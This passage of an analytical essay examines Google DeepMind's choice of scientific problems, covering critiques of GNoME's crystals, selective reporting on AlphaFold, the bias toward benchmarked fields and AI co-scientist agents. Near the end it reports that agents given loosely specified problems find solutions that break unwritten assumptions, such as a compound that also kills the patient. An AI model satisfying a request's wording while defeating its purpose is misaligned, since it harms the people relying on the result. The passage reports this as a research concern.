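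One entry, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium in separate, regular positions. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random. Its structure would then be the same as that of a lanthanum compound chemists already knew. Cheetham and Seshadri found many cases like this, and the pattern shows up across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types among the stable crystals make up about a third of the list, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 percent of structures.

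They also picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random and matched every one to a known structure. That sample is too small to show how many new structures the list contains. If a tenth of the entries, more than 38,000 crystals, were new, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Across the full list, more than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in minute quantities, and about 23,500 others contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. These radioactive compounds make up about 11 percent of the list.

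Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method's overall compositions were credible and expected some new compounds to be among them. A known structure with a new composition can also be valuable, and they note that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that were already known. A much longer list of compounds would help with such exploration, provided chemists can make them.

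The same calculation cannot measure usefulness, which depends on the job and usually on several properties. GNoME's results include more than 500 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might improve batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples in the original paper contain ions such as telluride and iodide. These let lithium move easily but tend to break down at the voltages in a battery. Oxide and fluoride ions survive those voltages but usually hold the lithium too tightly. A search that maximised conductivity alone would favour the first group. To combine conductivity with durability, cost and ease of manufacture in a single score, somebody would have to decide how much each one counts.

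In 2026 Kohli repeated the figures of 2.2 million crystals and 800 years, but acknowledged that chemists must still make and test the most promising candidates. He hopes automated laboratories will speed this up, and mentions the A-Lab in Berkeley. But critics of the A-Lab's first results reported "systematic errors all the way through", in both the computing and the experiments, according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*. Two years after the GNoME paper appeared, there were also calls to retract it because many of its crystals duplicated known ones, according to an article reposted on an investors' forum as *OT: AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*.

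A 2024 paper by MIT student Aidan Toner-Rodgers seemed to show that AI helped materials scientists make more discoveries. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### When the next step is slower

Both cases run into a slower step after the one that AI sped up. For AlphaFold it is finding out what proteins do, and for GNoME it is making and testing crystals. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If AI makes a step k times faster, and that step used to take a share s of the total time, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

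1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, and finding the structure of its target takes one of them. Even if AI made that step instantaneous, the project would still take eleven years, so it would be only about 1.09 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the projects that matter most to the root node idea, which are those that nobody would have started without the faster step, such as Pauli's work on Tmem81.

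If AI proposes ideas faster than scientists can test them, backlogs of untested hypotheses may grow even if research doesn't slow down. For example, a group that used to test 20 of its 30 ideas and now tests 25 of 50 has a backlog of 25 instead of 10, but it is doing more experiments and may be choosing better ones.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the lab's own researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Validation matters to the importance test because how much a solution unlocks depends partly on the spare capacity to carry out the next step. Thousands of biology laboratories could use a protein structure the day it appeared, but far fewer chemists were ready to make hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar crystals. A lab that considered this capacity in advance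 might still choose to work on materials, but it would have reason to spend more of its money on synthesis.

### Which results the lab reports

Google DeepMind presents AlphaFold's record favourably even where the evidence is good. The table sets its fifth-anniversary article beside the study it commissioned.

| Subject | Hassabis and colleagues | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures | Over 40% more "novel" structures | 45–49% more structures of all kinds, with novelty measured separately |
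| Citations in clinical articles | Twice as likely | Almost twice as likely for papers, but no significant link for researchers or laboratories |
| Citations in patents | Significantly more likely | 23–34% more likely, similar to other leading methods |
| Share of research on disease | Over 30% | 9.4% of papers citing AlphaFold directly and 14.8% of those further down the citation chain, against about 24% in structural biology generally |

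The article does not attribute its disease figure to the study and may use a broader definition. In the other three rows, the lab reports a real finding but leaves out facts that would make it less impressive.

The choice of projects is a bigger problem than the choice of figures. By Kohli's count, the science unit has taken on sixteen to eighteen problems, and AlphaFold and GNoME are only two of them. AlphaFold is famous because it worked, but its success doesn't show whether the lab's rule is excellent at finding root node problems or the lab was lucky once. Projects that the unit dropped, or finished to little effect, would help answer that, but they are much harder to identify from what the lab publishes. A low success rate would not necessarily count against the rule, since one AlphaFold could easily be worth a dozen failures. But it would change how confident anyone should be when the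 lab calls its next project a root node problem.

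## The criticism that the approach favours problems with benchmarks

In 2019, a year before AlphaFold 2, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi told WIRED that protein folding was an unusually well-defined problem, and that success with it might not carry over to messier parts of biology. Protein folding had an excellent benchmark in CASP, meaning a fixed, shared test on which people can compare different methods. AlQuraishi's caution about one problem can be extended into an objection to how Google DeepMind chooses all of them:

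1. The suitability test admits only problems with a measure of success and with data or a simulator.
2. Such problems are not a fair sample of the important ones.
3. So attention and money drift away from important problems that are hard to measure.

A lab that takes on only measurable problems will have a lopsided set of projects. The conclusion that other problems lose out also depends on the assumption that some of the people or money would otherwise have gone to them.

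AlQuraishi and the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten were discussing DeepMind's success with proteins, while the best statistical evidence for the criticism concerns AI in the natural sciences generally. None of these critics is attacking the phrase "root node problem". The lab has also raised the worry itself, in an essay on AI and science policy by Griffin and colleagues, which lists among the risks to creativity that scientists might "over-focus on disciplines and problems that are best-suited to AI".

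### Was protein folding a special case?

Listgarten (2024), in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT*, wrote that protein structure prediction was arguably the only challenge in biology, and possibly in all the sciences, that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. The problem was easy to define in numbers, there was enough data to train a complex model, and researchers could test predictions against known structures that the model had not seen. The resulting score was easy to understand and roughly matched what users needed. Listgarten thinks very few scientific problems have all these features, and that the most interesting questions may not have been formulated yet.

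Listgarten also cites a conservative estimate that it would cost $20 billion to replace the Protein Data Bank, the source of the structures used to train AlphaFold 2. Researchers had far fewer structures for RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions and has other functions. As of 2022 there were 1,663, about a hundredth of the number used to train AlphaFold 2.

Listgarten argues that AI can't fill such gaps just by training on its own output, because it needs new information from another source. A physics simulation can supply that information, and so can an outside check that rejects bad examples. This fits two of the lab's successes. EPFL's simulator contained knowledge of plasma physics, and Lean rejected AlphaProof's faulty proofs. A field without a good simulator or a cheap way to check results has to pay for experiments.

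Noble (2024), in *Response to "The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data"*, agreed that protein folding was an outlier but expected genome data to become abundant. One person's genome comes to about 30 million DNA letters if only the parts that differ between people are stored. Sequencing 300 million Americans would therefore produce 9 × 10¹⁵ letters, comparable in size to a 400-terabyte collection of web pages used to train language models.

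AlphaGenome, a DeepMind genomics model, has since provided evidence for both sides. It takes up to a million DNA letters as input and predicts how changes to them affect gene activity. According to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, it matched or beat the best outside models on 25 of 26 tests of genetic variants. The improvements were often modest, though. On one test, the correlation between predicted and measured effects on gene activity rose from 0.39 to 0.49, where 1 would mean ranking every effect correctly. David Kelley, who works at another Alphabet company and has collaborated with the developers, called the model "incremental but real progress" in Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA's 'dark matter'*.

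AlphaGenome does worse at predicting how gene activity differs between people, which matters a great deal in medicine. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, used data from 953 people to test whether those with higher predicted activity in a gene actually had higher activity. The correlation was positive for 72 percent of gene-tissue combinations. The figure for Enformer, an earlier DeepMind model, was 45 percent, so its predictions got the direction wrong more often than not. But AlphaGenome was still less accurate than much simpler statistical models trained on individuals' data.

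DeepMind had trained AlphaGenome on a standard reference genome and average activity levels. A model can learn from these which genes are more active than others without learning how a particular gene's activity differs between people. Training on personal genomes helps to a limited extent. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (Spiro, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains came mainly from identifying individual variants that predict activity. The models learned little that carried over to other parts of the genome.

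AlQuraishi's caution has held up well in genomics. Listgarten's "only" looks too strong, because in 2023 DeepMind released a weather model that was faster and more accurate than traditional forecasting. But weather forecasting also has a clear target, plenty of data and a constant supply of new cases for testing predictions, so the model's success supports her explanation of why AlphaFold worked. The lab's results in mathematics don't show whether she was right, because she was writing about biology, chemistry and physics.

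### Is attention drifting towards measurable problems?

The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They trained a language model to detect from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI, then ran it on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

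To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They took a batch of papers, found the average position c, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. The typical extent was 4.63 percent smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The claim that AI shrinks the range of topics by 5 percent comes from this figure, but the figure compares two groups of papers, so AI papers could cluster more tightly while science as a whole covered the same ground or more. The measure also depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, although a separate measure of how evenly the papers spread out showed the same concentration.

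The study's other headline figure, a 22 percent fall in scientists' engagement with one another, is based on citations and doesn't measure how much scientists talk or work together. Hao and colleagues count two papers that cite the same earlier paper as engaged if one of them also cites the other. This happened 22 percent less often when the earlier paper used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

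Two less prominent results are more relevant to choosing problems. Hao and colleagues found that AI uptake was almost unrelated to how topical a subject was, the impact its research already had or the priority funders gave it. The availability of data did seem to matter a lot, as the objection predicts. But an AI paper and the papers citing it together covered 3.46 percent more ground than a non-AI paper and those citing it, so the narrowing does not come from AI papers leading to narrower follow-up work.

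Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The productivity gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists may still be more likely to adopt AI. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a far smaller publication gap between AlphaFold's users and similar colleagues. Their finding concerns one tool and a different comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that AI itself triples anyone's output. Hao and colleagues also define AI broadly enough to include principal component analysis, a statistical technique older than the electronic computer, and their evidence on language models is preliminary.

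### Kohli's reply

When Lubroth put these findings to Kohli in May 2026, Kohli called them "a classic correlation versus causation phenomenon". He said that fields with plenty of data and experience of computing adopt AI first, and that the others will follow, and benefit too, as they collect data and build ways to measure progress.

The point about causation is fair, and Hao and colleagues largely agree with it. But the objection to DeepMind's approach only requires AI work to go where the data are, whether or not AI causes the narrowing. Kohli also explains the pattern by where the data are.

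His prediction that other fields will catch up is harder to judge. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in successive generations of AI methods, which casts some doubt on the idea that this is a passing phase. But AI papers were still such a small share of the total that adoption may be at an early stage. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the University of Chicago's summary of the project, says scientists' incentives will probably keep favouring what is already known unless somebody deliberately changes them.

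Kohli also said that fields will need to become more quantitative before they can use these techniques, which concedes much of the objection. Many fields can do this with enough money, and Kohli has a good case there, but others may be unable to. Hao and colleagues point to questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily limited. For example, very little evidence remains of how life on Earth began billions of years ago.

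### When a good score means a poor forecast

Even a field with excellent data can have a misleading metric. Griffin and colleagues write that DeepMind's weather team found models could score well by making blurry forecasts, which predict some rain over a large area instead of a storm in one place. A sharp forecast that puts the storm slightly out of position gets a "double penalty", once for missing the storm where it happened and again for predicting one where it didn't.

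In an invented example, five towns lie in a row, and a storm drops 10 millimetres of rain on the middle one. The score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Rain predicted in the five towns (mm) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, one town out | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | 200 |
| No rain | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Drizzle everywhere | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 80 |

The drizzle forecast gets the best score, and even a forecast of no rain scores better than one that puts the storm one town away. Yet only the storm forecast would have led anybody in the area to prepare. A model trained to reduce this score will learn to blur its forecasts whenever a storm's path is uncertain.

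The team began with a simple measure based on a few variables, such as surface temperature, and used it to improve the model step by step. It then tested the model on more than 1,300 metrics, inspired by the scorecard of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Using many metrics makes it harder for a model to score well while neglecting some part of the weather, but it doesn't remove a flaw that many of the metrics share. The team therefore also tested the model on practical tasks, such as predicting the tracks of cyclones and describing atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moisture that can cause floods.

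These tasks are a better check on blurring, because a forecast that spreads a cyclone over too wide an area gives a poor track. Griffin and colleagues also report that the model predicted Hurricane Beryl's landfall in Texas seven days ahead, while non-AI models predicted landfall in Mexico until three days before. This is a single example, selected by the lab. Still, forecasters can repeat the test with every storm, and few other sciences have their predictions corrected so often.

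The genomics results involve a similar mismatch. A high score for predicting activity across the genome is an achievement, but it was a poor guide to whether Enformer could predict differences between people. In both cases, researchers discovered the problem because they could also measure something closer to what users wanted. Without a second test, a lab could spend years improving its score without knowing that it was using the wrong measure.

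### Questions without a score

Hassabis's own favourite questions are hard cases for the suitability test. He told Manyika that a childhood obsession with the nature of reality and consciousness led him into science and AI. His questions include what time is, what gravity is and how gravity fits with the quantum world. Answers could open new branches of research, so these questions look like strong candidates for root nodes. But it is hard to see what metric a system should optimise to find the answers.

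The difficulty varies by question. Physicists have plenty of data on gravity, but general relativity already fits nearly all of it, so accuracy on those data does little to distinguish between theories that might replace it. Researchers who study consciousness disagree about what to measure. A lab could collect data on when people report being conscious and score its predictions, but it might predict the reports very well without explaining why there is any experience behind them.

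Kohli's general answer to this kind of problem, as he told Lubroth, is that science advances when a theory gets better at explaining measurements, and that new concepts can be ways of compressing complicated solutions. This suggests a way to score even a revolutionary theory. Lubroth's example was Einstein's replacement of the ether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light. But Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory predicted the same measurements as special relativity, so the two would score equally on accuracy. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory partly because it was simpler, but Kohli told Sequoia Capital that simplicity has no crisp definition and depends on the human observer.

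Hassabis's position is still consistent, because he presents the suitability test as a guide to what today's techniques can do and hopes that AI will eventually help with the deeper questions, partly by suggesting new conjectures. But a problem has a search space and an objective only after somebody has asked the right question, and he calls asking it the hardest part of science.

### The case for choosing measurable problems

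A lab should work where its tools help. DeepMind has no obvious advantage in studying consciousness, and if it spent its computing budget there out of fairness, the world might miss out on another advance like AlphaFold and gain very little. Universities and public funders can support work on other problems. Griffin and colleagues recommend continuing to support exploratory research and research that doesn't use AI.

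This defence, like that of the consensus rule, depends on other funders choosing differently from DeepMind. But Griffin and colleagues also want a major new global fund for the most important "AI-shaped" scientific problems, which applicants would identify in the style of David Hilbert's list of 23 problems in mathematics. Proposals would have to explain why a problem suits AI, how to evaluate progress on it and, as a sensible safeguard, why others might neglect it. Such a fund could do a lot of good if the money is additional, but if governments take it from ordinary research grants, they will start applying the suitability test to budgets that were supposed to cover the problems DeepMind leaves out.

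A clear measure also helps a lab avoid fooling itself and lets outsiders check its claims. Because CASP tested teams on unpublished structures, biologists could believe the AlphaFold result even though it came from a company with reason to promote it. The argument over GNoME's crystals was much harder to resolve, partly because a computer could score their stability but couldn't determine whether they were new in a way that mattered to chemists. A claim of progress on the nature of time would be even harder to check.

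Researchers can also build benchmarks. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis set up CASP long after scientists had recognised the protein folding problem, which makes it the best counterexample to the idea that the line between measurable and unmeasurable problems is fixed. But Griffin and colleagues admit that CASP would be hard to reproduce quickly, and it relied on experimenters who were already determining structures. Anyone building a benchmark for the virtual cell, let alone consciousness, would first have to settle what counts as an answer, which CASP's organisers didn't have to do.

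### Do general agents loosen the limit?

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes scientific autonomy from prediction, in which people typically choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. More general systems could do more of this work. Google's AI co-scientist, launched in 2025, uses several copies of the Gemini language model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and to edit the best ones. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that the system's first answer may be little better than Gemini's own, but that its answers improve over days of computation. He tentatively attributes this to Gemini being better at judging ideas than at coming up with them.

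The system therefore doesn't need a special dataset or a numerical objective for each problem. It can draw on the published literature and use Gemini to judge which ideas to pursue, much as the agents behind the Cohen-Lenstra proof relied on reviewers. This lets it work on many questions that AlphaFold's methods could not have handled.

People still have to specify what they want, and this becomes harder as the agents improve. Kohli calls this a "specification problem". Scientists working with these agents find that, unless they describe a problem very precisely, the agents tend to find solutions that break unwritten assumptions. For example, a researcher who asks only for a compound that kills a bacterium might get one that would also kill the patient. As in the tidier example of the drizzle forecast, the agent satisfies the request as written but misses its purpose.

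Someone must also check whether the answer is right. Lubroth mentioned that AI co-scientist took 48 hours to rediscover an unpublished mechanism by which bacteria transfer genes, which a laboratory had spent more than ten years working out. The result was impressive, and it was easy to check because the laboratory already had the answer. An untested hypothesis has no known answer to check against, and Gemini's ranking can't replace an experiment.

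Kohli expects the pace of research to depend on choosing the right problem, stating it precisely and validating the result. Agents can therefore do much of the search without a score, but scientists still need a way to recognise success at the end. A good experiment would be enough for many questions in biology and chemistry, so the lack of a benchmark is less of an obstacle there than it was, but this helps much less with consciousness. Kohli can imagine people one day asking an AI which problem humanity should care about most, but he told Lubroth that the AI would need a model of society to answer, which is not currently possible.
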